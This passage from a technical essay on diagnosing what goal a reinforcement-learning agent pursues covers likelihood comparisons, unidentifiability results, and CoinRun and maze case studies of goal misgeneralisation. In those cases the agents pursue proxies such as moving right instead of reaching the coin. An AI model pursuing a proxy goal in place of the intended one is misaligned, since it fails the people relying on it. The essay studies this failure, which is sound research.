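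The error-rate model has the same problem if it averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, because an agent with an error rate near 1 reliably does the wrong thing. On the 5 by 5 grid, all eight of the agent's moves are errors under the goal "stay in the starting square", yet that goal scores −8.15, much better than random choice and only 1.1 nats below the corner. Restricting the average to error rates below 0.5 solves the problem, giving the starting square a score of −13.69 and the corner −6.36.

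An investigator diagnosing a failed agent should use one of these corrections. Otherwise, a CoinRun agent that avoided coins could appear to be seeking them. Avoiding coins can still be a candidate goal, but the investigator should list it separately from seeking them.

A score of zero is harder to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest possible score in a maze with no cheese, so a zero there can't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

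### Predicting new levels

Fitting a goal to some trajectories and testing it on others guards against goals that match one recording too closely. The investigator uses the first set to choose the goal and estimate how often the agent errs, then calculates how well the result predicts the second set. The table does this for the grid, using the original average over all error rates. The middle column shows how well each explanation predicts the second trajectory after learning from the first. (Rounding makes some of the totals differ by 0.01.)

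| Explanation | First trajectory | Second, given the first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | −7.05 | −1.13 | −8.18 |
| Reach any one of 25 squares | −9.32 | −1.94 | −11.27 |
| Last-action rules | −7.94 | −5.82 | −13.75 |
| Reach the cheese | −12.40 | −6.82 | −19.22 |
| Uniform random choice | −11.09 | −6.93 | −18.02 |

The rules predict the first trajectory better than the open list of squares does, but the open list predicts the second better by almost 4 nats. Most of the open list's penalty for starting with 25 squares falls on the first trajectory, which narrows them down to a few that predict the second well. The rules were fitted to an alternation that didn't recur. A score based on predicting new trajectories therefore depends much less on the starting probabilities than a Bayes factor does. However, it makes less use of the data, because the trajectories used for fitting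 don't count towards the score.

The investigator should hold out whole levels for testing rather than individual steps. If the fitting data included steps 10 and 12 of a walk down a corridor, a flexible reward could predict step 11 without capturing anything about the agent's goal. Holding out the whole level removes those neighbouring steps from the fitting data. Brown and Young similarly tested their object scores on pairs of objects that they had left out of the fitting.

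With plenty of levels, the investigator can split them into four groups, fit on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each group has been used for testing. The total test score then counts each level once. One goal's lead over the other also needs an error margin. A standard way to get one is to draw levels at random from the set, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original, and recalculate the lead. Doing this 1,000 times shows how much the lead depends on which levels were in the sample. Drawing individual steps instead of whole levels would make the margin much too small, because a hundred steps down one long corridor may reflect a single decision at its entrance.

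### Checking whether the winner fits

One candidate will always fit the behaviour best, even if all of them are wrong. Including random choice in the comparison helps identify an agent that moves at random, but not one that behaves in an orderly way that no candidate describes, since a poor explanation can easily fit that behaviour better than random choice does.

To check the winning goal, the investigator can use the behaviour model, with the goal's fitted error rate or β, to simulate perhaps 1,000 trajectories from the same starting points and levels as the real ones. If the explanation is right, the real trajectories should look like the simulated ones in where episodes end, how long they take, which way the agent turns at junctions, and where it makes mistakes.

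On the grid, simulated agents that want to reach the corner and never err take eight moves from (1,1), as the real agent did. But right and up are usually equally good moves, and the simulated agents choose between them at random, so only one in 64 alternates all the way. The corner goal therefore explains where the real agent went and how many moves it took, but probably not its zigzag. The agent may have this goal and also a habit for breaking ties. Researchers could add such a habit to the model and test it on new trajectories.

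Where an agent's errors fall along its route can also be revealing. On its slow route to the blue balloon, Orseau and colleagues' triangle took 30 more steps than it needed, so it must have made at least 15 wrong moves. The error-rate model assumes that mistakes are scattered along the route. If the mistakes came in one long detour, simulations from the model would rarely produce a similar route, and the investigator should ask whether the triangle was briefly heading for something else.

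When an agent's behaviour differs from the simulated behaviour under a candidate goal, the fault may lie in the behaviour model rather than the goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent dies on 20 of 100 levels, always at a saw, while simulated agents with the goal "move right" die about equally often at saws and chasms. The real agent may well have the same goal but be bad at judging saws, in which case the model could be given a higher error rate near saws. If "move right" still fits better than the other goals after this change, the diagnosis holds, but if the ranking of the goals changes, the original result was an artefact of how the model handled mistakes.

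### A procedure

1. List the candidate goals, a set of reactive rules and uniform random choice. Write down their starting probabilities before looking at the test trajectories.
2. Collect trajectories from many levels and starting points. Leave out levels where the agent can't affect any of the goals, and count identical runs once. Make sure that many levels require different actions for different goals.
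3. Set aside about a quarter of the levels.
4. On the remaining levels, calculate each explanation's log-likelihood. Use the same behaviour model for all the goals, and restrict it to error rates below 0.5 or to positive values of β.
5. Add the logarithm of each starting probability and compare the totals. Repeat with other reasonable starting probabilities and a second behaviour model. If the winner changes, report that the recordings don't settle the question, and collect trajectories on which the leading explanations disagree.
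6. Score all the explanations on the levels set aside, and resample whole levels to see how secure the lead is.
7. Simulate the winner on those levels and compare its routes, endings and mistakes with the real ones.

The investigator should report that no candidate goal fits if random choice or a reactive rule predicts the new levels at least as well as the best goal does. They should report the same if simulated agents fail to reproduce the main features of the behaviour and no reasonable change to the behaviour model helps. The true goal may be missing from the list, or the agent's capabilities may have failed. If the agent still clears obstacles and ends up in similar places from level to level, its goal is probably missing, and the investigator should propose new candidates and test them on fresh levels. If it dies or gets stuck, and has no consistent destination, a capability failure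 is the better explanation.

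## When different goals predict the same behaviour

A trajectory gives evidence for one goal over another only at steps where the two goals assign different probabilities to the agent's action. Even a long trajectory can contain few such steps, and some pairs of goals predict the same behaviour in every trajectory. Different goals can also predict exactly the same actions when combined with different kinds of mistakes.

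### Evidence per step

On the 5 by 5 grid, the agent's zigzag from (1,1) to the top-right corner favours the corner over the cheese by 9.89 nats if the error rate is fixed at 10%. The table shows how much each move contributes.

| Square | Move | Probability if the goal is the corner | Probability if the goal is the cheese | Evidence for the corner (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | Right | 0.45 | 0.033 | 2.60 |
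| (2,1) | Up | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| (2,2) | Right | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| (3,2) | Up | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| (3,3) | Right | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| (4,3) | Up | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| (4,4) | Right | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| (5,4) | Up | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Three of the eight moves don't help distinguish the two goals, because they are moves up from positions where up is equally good for both. The first move right helps most because it is one of three bad moves for reaching the cheese, while each later move right is one of only two. The last move up is good for both goals, but it is the only good move for reaching the corner, whereas an agent seeking the cheese could equally well have gone left.

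The squares where the agent went up could still have been informative. At (2,1), a move right would have added 2.20 nats for the corner, and a move left would have added 2.20 nats for the cheese. An investigator can work out before a test how much evidence to expect from a square, by averaging over the moves the agent might make. If the agent's goal is the corner, the expected evidence at (2,1) is

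0.45 ln 9 + 0.45 ln 1 + 0.05 ln 1 + 0.05 ln(1/9) = 0.88 nats

where the terms are for right, up, down and left.

A long trajectory can provide less evidence about an agent's goal than a short one. In a corridor with both targets beyond the far end, both goals predict the same steps, so even a hundred steps add no evidence. A single step at a junction where each goal has a different best move adds ln 27, or 3.30 nats.

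This changes a little if the investigator averages over error rates. After a hundred faultless steps in the corridor, the model gives a good move a probability of 101/102, and the step at the junction then provides 5.71 nats of evidence. Without the corridor, it would provide only 1.10. The corridor doesn't favour either goal, but it makes the agent look reliable, and the model applies the same error rate at junctions. That is doubtful, since walking down a corridor is easier than choosing an exit. It would be safer to estimate the error rate from squares where the agent had a real choice.

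### Two kinds of ambiguity

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward. One is *representational unidentifiability*, where different rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. For example, multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to it in every state, doesn't change the optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh convert rewards to a standard form by subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two rewards are equivalent in every environment exactly when their standard forms match. No experiment could show whether an agent values the coin at 1 or at 10, because its optimal behaviour would be the same either way.

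Adding a constant to the reward is harmless in their setting because the agent collects reward forever. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode, so an extra point per step would reward waiting. With a discount factor of 0.999, staying alive for the full 1,000 steps would be worth about 632 points, far more than the 10 points for the coin.

*Experimental unidentifiability* means that candidate rewards predict the same behaviour in the environments observed so far, but would predict different behaviour in others. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze takes a shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Watching the agent in the same maze for longer wouldn't show which is true. When the experimenter moves the walls, the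 agent's behaviour shows that it also values y, and that it prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment can measure the reward as precisely as they like. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent direct choices between states. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. If the agent is indifferent at some α, the state's value is 1 − α on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The experimenter can test many states in the same environment, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

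Running these gambles in CoinRun would require teleporting the character. Amin and Singh also tested a more limited form of control, in which the experimenter could only place walls in 10 by 10 mazes. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the estimate for the worst-judged square was off by more than 5 points on average, even with the best combination of maze and settings. Varying the environment removes this kind of ambiguity, and Langosco and colleagues used the same idea when they let the CoinRun character pass through the end wall.

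### Reward shaping

Rescaled rewards are easy to recognise, but two equivalent rewards can also look like quite different goals. In *reward shaping*, a designer adds a bonus to each move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and Φ, the *potential*, gives each state a number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with proving that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

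Suppose the agent on the grid gets 1 point for reaching the top-right corner, and γ is 0.9. The cheese square has a potential of 1, and every other square has a potential of 0. The shaped reward gives the agent 0.9 points for entering the cheese square, so it looks like a reward for getting cheese. But the agent loses 1 point if it leaves on the next move, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the visit adds nothing to its total. Staying longer doesn't help, because the agent loses 0.1 points for each extra step and the discounted total for the visit is still zero once it leaves. An agent trained perfectly on either the original or the shaped reward would go straight to the corner.

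The potential has to be zero wherever an episode can end. Otherwise the agent could collect the 0.9 just before time ran out and never lose it.

The two rewards also give any recording the same likelihood under the Boltzmann and soft-optimal behaviour models. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), which cancels in both formulas. Restricting candidates to rewards that depend only on the current state removes most shaped versions, because the shaping bonus depends on two states.

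Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data would lead to the same result in the intended application. An investigator who wants to know where the agent will go can treat the corner goal and its shaped versions as the same goal and report the simplest one. The ambiguity between x and y is harmful if the agent may later enter a maze where x is far away.

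### A wrong goal or a wrong way of pursuing it

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They wrote about inferring what humans want, but most of their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's skill, biases and habitual errors, so a behaviour model is an assumption about the planner. Their argument has five steps.

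1. Behaviour reveals only the policy. An observer who knew what the agent would do in every state would still have to divide the policy into a planner and a reward.
2. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns the reward into the policy. One that always works is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines the planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines the action-matching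 reward with a planner that takes whichever action pays most immediately.
4. Every pair that fits has an opposite that fits equally well and is about equally simple. A mouse that wants cheese and skilfully gets it behaves exactly like a mouse that wants to avoid cheese and systematically does the reverse of what would achieve that.
5. The true pair is probably *more* complex than the absurd ones. A full account of a person's irrationality would have to include, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

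So a preference for simplicity would favour an absurd explanation over the true one, and couldn't distinguish the true one from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, as Orseau and colleagues suggested for reactive rules, but find that this doesn't remove the problem.

The third and fourth steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true pair could have the shortest description. The fifth is a conjecture supported by evidence about people. It is less convincing for a maze agent, because "search for the shortest path to the corner" is a short program. If the agent really acts this way, the sensible explanation may be as simple as any other. But the absurd pairs would still be nearly as simple, so simplicity would give at best a slight preference for the sensible explanation.

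One could object that the same argument would make the laws of physics unknowable, a conclusion physicists don't draw. They explain events by laws and starting conditions, but a "law" that took no starting conditions as input and simply produced the events would have a program about as short, because that program could contain the real laws and conditions. The comparison suggests that program length is a poor measure of how good an explanation is, but it doesn't provide a better one.

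Armstrong and Mindermann recommend assumptions about competence. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. One such assumption is that error rates are below 0.5. This excludes the mouse that wants to avoid cheese and always gets it wrong, as well as planners that ignore the goal. But it also excludes real agents with systematic faults. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but acts as though cheese is always in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, most of its moves may be errors for the cheese goal, so the restricted model will favour the corner as the goal.

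In training, the maze agent reliably reached the cheese in the corner, so any proposed fault must have done little harm in those levels. This rules out a mouse that wanted cheese but usually walked away from it, but not one that wanted cheese and believed it was in the corner. Under the definition from Langosco and colleagues, the mouse with the false belief still counts as goal misgeneralisation, because it behaves as if it were optimising for the corner. The false belief is less plausible if the cheese is in plain view, because the agent must be ignoring part of what it sees.

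A third possibility is to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but the algorithms differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Reading the code would settle the question as long as the variables mean what their names suggest, but a neural network has no such names. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in practice we could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, although we would already be making many assumptions about how people act.

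### Small errors in the behaviour model

Investigators must assume a behaviour model, and it will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a tiny error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward, even when the investigator knows the agent's full policy. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart.

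If an agent's policy differs even slightly from what the Boltzmann or soft-optimal model predicts, an investigator can mistake a reward for its opposite. When a reward R is very small, R and −R both produce almost random behaviour, so a tiny difference in policy is enough to confuse them. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward larger without changing the behaviour.

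Another result is that an investigator who assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can infer a reward far from the true one. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B. Take any reward for this environment and make a second version that gives 90 points more for going from A to B and 100 points less for going from B to C. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, these changes cancel out, since 0.9 × 100 is 90, and the agent behaves the same under both rewards. If the factor is 0.95, the route through B is worth 5 points less under the second reward, which may be enough to make the direct route better. An investigator who wrongly assumes 0.95 will infer the same reward in both cases, and it can't be close to both of the true ones. With large enough changes, this can happen however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one.

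Skalse and Abate prove the same for mistakes about how the environment works. In one of their examples, the agent's moves on a grid sometimes slip diagonally. Two rewards both favour going right on this grid, but only one of them would still favour going right if moves never slipped. The other would favour going left.

An error in the rationality parameter β is harmless in their analysis, because a larger reward can compensate for a smaller β. But if the size of the reward is fixed, a wrong β can make the evidence look stronger than it is, just as a wrong error rate can.

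These worst-case results all show that some pair of rewards causes trouble, but the pair may be very contrived. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards could avoid the problem if the set still contains the true reward. A short list of plain goals restricts the set in this way and excludes rewards with large bonuses that cancel. However, an error in the behaviour model can still favour the wrong goal on the list.

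For example, suppose an agent on the 5 by 5 grid has the goal of reaching cheese in the middle of the top row, at (3,5), but a fault makes it usually repeat its last move once it enters a corner. It starts at (1,2), goes up three times to the top-left corner, and pushes against the top edge for the remaining 20 steps. The investigator compares two goals: reaching the cheese, and being in the top-left corner for as long as possible. The table gives the log-likelihood of each goal under two models of the agent. The first assumes a 10% error rate, and the second adds the fault, with a 95% chance that an agent in a corner repeats its last move.

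| Behaviour model | Reach the cheese | Be in the top-left corner | Corner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors only | −70.42 | −16.29 | 54.13 |
| Ordinary errors and getting stuck | −3.39 | −0.87 | 2.51 |

The ordinary model is wrong in only four of the 25 squares, but it favours the wrong goal by 54 nats. An investigator using it would diagnose goal misgeneralisation with great confidence, even though the agent has the intended goal and a capability failure. Almost all that lead comes from the 20 steps against the edge. The model treats each step as a separate mistake under the cheese goal, although they all have the same cause. Once the model includes the fault, those steps contribute only 0.43 nats.

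The agent's behaviour away from corners is more informative. Suppose it starts at (2,2), goes right once and then up three times, and reaches the cheese. This trajectory favours the cheese by 4.28 nats, enough to reverse the result under the corrected model. Under the ordinary model, it would take 13 such trajectories to outweigh the first one. Before trusting the result, an investigator could put the agent in each of the other corners, where the top-left goal predicts that it will leave and the fault predicts that it will often get stuck.

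### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard make the more basic objection that there may be no fact about which goal an agent has. They give the example of a mouse that wants cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, now or later, or want it only to stop being hungry. As with the goal of winning a tennis match, the description can always be made narrower, and the observer decides where to stop. A mouse might also search for something yellow and reliably end up with cheese, so what it is looking for depends partly on what its surroundings contain.

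They also argue that behavioural measures of goals are in tension with the philosophy behind those measures. On Dennett's view, we are justified in treating a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. But several descriptions may predict the system well, and on this view all of them can be valid. They therefore deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively.

They don't expect that inspecting an agent's network will reveal its goal either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. That classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks sorted data points and took no actions, and a better method of reading the weights might have succeeded. The result still illustrates that networks with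 different weights can perform the same task, which makes it harder to find a goal by inspection.

A goal can be justified by the predictions it makes, even though the investigator chooses the candidate goals and the behaviour model, because the investigator doesn't choose what the agent does next. Two people who start with the same list, model and recordings will calculate the same likelihoods, and if the corner goal predicts that the agent will leave a dead end, anyone can check whether it does. Some of the questions about cheese can also be tested. To find out whether the agent wants cheese or anything yellow, the investigator can offer it a choice, as Langosco and colleagues did with the yellow gem and the red line.

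Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a version of this reply. They accept that goals may be useful heuristics and that measuring them isn't a mistake, provided researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the methods only in suitable settings. But they doubt that anyone can define goals precisely enough outside toy examples. They propose watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the agent's goal is.

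We can't use predictions to choose between descriptions of an agent that predict the same behaviour in every environment, and we usually don't need to. But the difference may matter if someone changes the agent. An agent that wants cheese but gets stuck in corners and an agent that wants to be in corners can look alike in many recordings. If more training removed the tendency to get stuck, the first agent would go to the cheese, while the second would still go to a corner.

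## The CoinRun agent: coin, end wall or rightward movement

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) wrote that the CoinRun agent they had trained had learned to "reach the far right end of the level" in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. By 2022 they had tried letting the character pass through the end wall, and they concluded instead that the agent's goal was to move right. A third possibility is that the agent has no goal and simply presses right, jumping when something is in the way.

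The table gives what each explanation predicts in three tests.

| Explanation | Coin moved to mid-level | Coin made invisible | End wall made passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Go to the coin | Collect fewer coins | Turn back for a missed coin |
| Reach the end wall | Run past the coin | Collect about as many coins | Stay at the wall or return to it |
| Move as far right as possible | Run past the coin | Collect about as many coins | Go through the wall |
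| Press right and jump, with no goal | Run past the coin | Collect about as many coins | Go through the wall |

The last two rows are the same, so these tests can't distinguish a goal of moving right from a rule that happens to move the character right.

### Coins collected by accident

Koch and colleagues report that in levels where the coin had been moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles on the way. It also ran into some coins. A coin often lies on or near the path to the right, so an agent that isn't pursuing coins will still collect many of them.

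Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how often an agent gets the coin when it has been moved. They trained the agent with the same number of levels and training steps as the original experiment, then tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a baseline, this result could be mistaken for that of a slightly clumsy agent that seeks the coin.

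The most direct comparison is to test the same agent with the coin visible and with it invisible. Touching an invisible coin still earns the reward, but the agent can't aim for it, so it can only collect the coin by accident. If the agent collects more coins when it can see them, seeing the coin must affect what it does. Its skill at jumping and dodging is the same in both tests, so skill can't explain a difference.

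Shah and colleagues ran this test when they replicated the CoinRun experiment. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, which the original agent lacked. They averaged their results over ten training runs and tested each trained agent for 1,000 episodes. The reward was nearly identical whether or not the coin was visible. They concluded that the agent was hitting coins at random on its way to the end.

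In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues counted how often an agent reached the end of the level without the coin. Even for the agent that had never trained with a moved coin, this rate was lower when the coin was visible than in the invisible-coin baseline. A visible coin may therefore have influenced that agent somewhat, perhaps by prompting an occasional jump. This is still far from the behaviour "reach the coin" predicts, which is going back for a missed coin.

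### An agent that just goes right

Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, a program that moves right, jumps right, or moves right and down at random, regardless of what is on the screen. The table gives the share of levels in which each agent got the coin.

| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both the coin and the right-hand end | 65.42% |
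| ACE agent pursuing the coin | 71.70% |

The standard agent's lead over random rightward moves is 3.63 percentage points, or about 6.5% more coins. With 50,000 levels, the lead has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so it isn't due to chance in which levels came up, though another training run might give a different figure. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may have got these extra coins simply by avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins.

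ACE is a proprietary algorithm owned by Aligned AI, where two of the paper's authors work, so they had an interest in the standard agent doing badly. It used unrewarded images from 50 of the new levels to produce two guesses at the reward, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could then pick the coin guess, and the agent trained further on it. The ACE agent is useful for diagnosis because it shows what coin-seeking looks like. In one level, the standard agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent goes back and gets the coin.

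The coin score is a coarse measure of whether an agent seeks the coin. An agent trained to seek the coin scored only 16 points more than one moving right at random, because many coins are easy to hit by accident and others are hard to reach without dying.

The standard agent and the random one could differ in how well they get through levels even though their coin scores are close, because the score depends on both how far an agent gets and what share of the coins it passes it also touches. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be anywhere along the level. An agent that always finishes and touches 59% of the coins it passes will score 59%, as will an agent that gets three-quarters of the way on average and touches 79% of them. An agent that jumps at random could easily touch a larger share of the coins it passes than one that jumps only over saws.

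To measure how well the agent goes right, an investigator should score it on how far right it gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check in their own environments, scoring each agent under both the proxy goal and the intended one to make sure that low reward came from pursuing the proxy and not from incompetence. Armstrong and colleagues report only the coin score. Langosco and colleagues counted arrivals at the end separately from deaths and stuck characters, which is one reason the two papers' figures look so different. According to Armstrong and colleagues, one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the baselines differed and thought the new scoring method reasonable.

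### Through the end wall

Of the three tests, only the one with a permeable end wall separates "reach the end wall" from "move right". When Langosco and colleagues ran this test, the agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it kept moving right, through the wall.

This is very strong evidence against a goal of *being* at the wall. If we treat each arrival as a single choice between staying and going through, and average over error rates below 0.5, the evidence favours "move right" over "stay at the wall" by 115 ln 2, or about 80 nats. That figure is too large to take literally, because all 114 choices came from the same project's agent and could share a cause. The most obvious one is that the agent never learned to stop. In training, touching the coin beside the wall ended the episode, so stopping there was never useful. But an agent that wanted to be at the wall and merely failed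 to stop should have turned round after going through it.

A goal of touching the wall *once* is harder to exclude. Like "reach the corner once" in the maze, it implies nothing about what the agent does after the first touch, and an agent with a strong habit of pressing right would go through the wall 114 times out of 114. Armstrong and colleagues define the agent's apparent goal similarly, as a reward for first getting to the right of the level. But their example of the agent jumping against the wall for ever fits "move right" better, because the agent had already earned that reward.

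An investigator could test whether the agent wants to touch the end wall or move right by making the wall permeable and starting the character on its far side. The agent would go left if it wanted to touch the wall and right if it wanted to move right. But it would see images unlike any in training, so confused behaviour would prove little about its goal.

### Why the value estimate points to the wall

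The CoinRun network has an *actor-critic* design with two outputs. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a *value estimate*, a forecast of how much reward the agent will collect from its current position. The two share most of the network.

Langosco and colleagues measured the network's value estimate for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the character kept going.

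The value estimate suggests that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, while its behaviour suggests that the goal is to move right. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) explains that the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose actions. Training uses the estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected and adjusts the policy accordingly, but after training the policy alone controls the character.

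Both outputs were right in training. The coin was always next to the end wall, so the wall reliably predicted reward. Pressing right was also correct nearly everywhere, including beside the wall, where it took the character into the coin. Nothing in training required the two outputs to agree about a wall that the character could walk through.

A candidate goal has to predict the agent's actions, so an investigator can't simply take it from the value estimate, which shows what the network associates with reward. The estimate seems to give the value of each state already, but an investigator who used it to predict actions would expect the agent to stay at the wall, which it never did.

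Other attempts to read the network gave less clear results. An earlier analysis, *Understanding RL Vision*, had found that the coin seemed to raise a CoinRun network's value estimate in ordinary levels. When jbkjr and Langosco applied its tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, but their search for a coin-detecting feature was inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier analysis, commented that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. The unfamiliar graphics could therefore explain some of the change. The network's behaviour was much clearer. When jbkjr and Langosco ran it in the new levels, it ignored the coin and went to the end, as their own agent did.

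### Is dodging saws enough?

The agent's skill makes people want to say that it has a goal. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments like this one as the most direct evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence" and says that the CoinRun agents learned "directional preferences". The word "directional" is accurate, but the experiments don't establish that the agent has a preference rather than a set of reflexes.

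Avoiding hazards is weak evidence by itself about the agent's goal. An agent following a rule like "jump when a saw is close" would avoid saws without having any destination. The goal of staying alive also explains the jumps, but an agent with only that goal would do better to stay at the start, where it doesn't need to jump.

The evidence excludes the crudest rule, "always press right". In one of the levels that Armstrong and colleagues show, the standard agent stays on the left because there are monsters ahead, near the coin, while the ACE agent jumps straight to the coin, which ends the level before the monsters matter. An agent that always pressed right would have run into the monsters. But adding one line to the rule, "wait if there are monsters ahead", would explain why the standard agent stays on the left.

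Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to go right because this is simple in terms of its actions, whereas going to the coin requires it to find something in the picture. This explanation is close to a reactive rule, and an agent that learned to go right for that reason might well have learned only the button presses.

Langosco and colleagues didn't calculate likelihoods for the CoinRun agent. Comparing a goal with a rule would need levels where the two lead to different actions. Suppose the way right is a dead end, and the character has to go left a little to climb onto a platform that leads over it. Moving left is then the best action for getting as far right as possible, but a mistake under "press right, and jump if blocked". With three available actions and an error rate of 10%, moving left has a probability of 0.9 under the goal and 0.05 under the rule. One such choice favours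 the goal by ln 18, or 2.89 nats, and ten of them in different levels would favour it by about 29 nats. If the agent jumped against the dead end instead, each choice would favour the rule by the same amount.

The comparison would also have to meet a few other conditions:

- The rules should be able to use the type and distance of the nearest obstacles, because a rule that can't detect saws would lose for an uninteresting reason.
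- The whole detour should fit on one screen. The original agent has no memory, so it could fail a longer detour even if it were pursuing the goal.
- The investigator needs the value of each action under "move right", which means planning through the game's jumps and moving enemies. This is much more work than solving a small grid.

### Training with a few moved coins

The agent might have ignored the coin because its network couldn't learn to recognise one. To find out how much the coin's position needed to vary in training, Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often the coin moved, the less often the agent ran past it to the end. A commenter on the blog post, adamShimi, noted that moving the coin 2% of the time was enough to cut these failures to about a third.

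That is a large effect from a small incentive. If an agent that runs right misses the coin in about 41% of levels with moved coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it loses less than 1% of the available reward when 2% of training levels have moved coins. The same commenter noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as that share rose, and wondered whether they had learned that going right wasn't enough but weren't yet competent at anything more complicated, though nobody has confirmed this.

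Shah and colleagues varied the training levels differently, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20%. The resulting agents coped with coins anywhere in the test levels, including places where they had never seen one, so they can't simply have learned to search the right-hand end.

A network can therefore learn to go for the coin when it trains on slightly more varied levels. This makes it less likely that the original agent was trying to get the coin and failing. It doesn't show what the original agent was pursuing, because the new agents learned different policies.

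### Which explanation survives

Experiments rule out "reach the coin" as the goal of agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Agents trained by several groups, using different algorithms and with or without memory, ran past the coin. Hiding it made little or no difference to how many coins they collected. Only a serious flaw common to all these experiments would make this explanation plausible again.

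The evidence rules out "stay at the end wall" as the goal of the original agent's policy, although that goal fits the agent's value estimate. The evidence is strongly one-sided, but it comes from one test by one group. I would want a replication before assuming that all CoinRun agents go through the wall, especially those with a different network.

"Move as far right as possible" is the best of the three goals because it is the only one that predicts what the agent does at both the coin and the permeable wall. It is still unclear whether it beats a good reactive rule. The two lead to the same prediction about whether the agent will stop for a coin, but to different predictions about what it will do at the first dead end.

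## The maze agents: corner or cheese

The CoinRun agent showed little sign of pursuing the coin. The maze agents' goals are harder to identify, because some of these agents go to the cheese in some mazes but not in others. Whether they go to it depends partly on how much the cheese's position varied in training.

### Widening the region

The agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner goes to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a square region at the top right, and varied the region's side length from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

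This surprised the researchers somewhat, because the corner is an imperfect proxy once the cheese can be a few squares away from it. A mouse that went to the corner square and stayed there would often have missed the cheese, so training did include distinguishing levels. But the mouse starts at the bottom left of the maze, and its routes to the corner and to cheese near it differ only in the last few steps.

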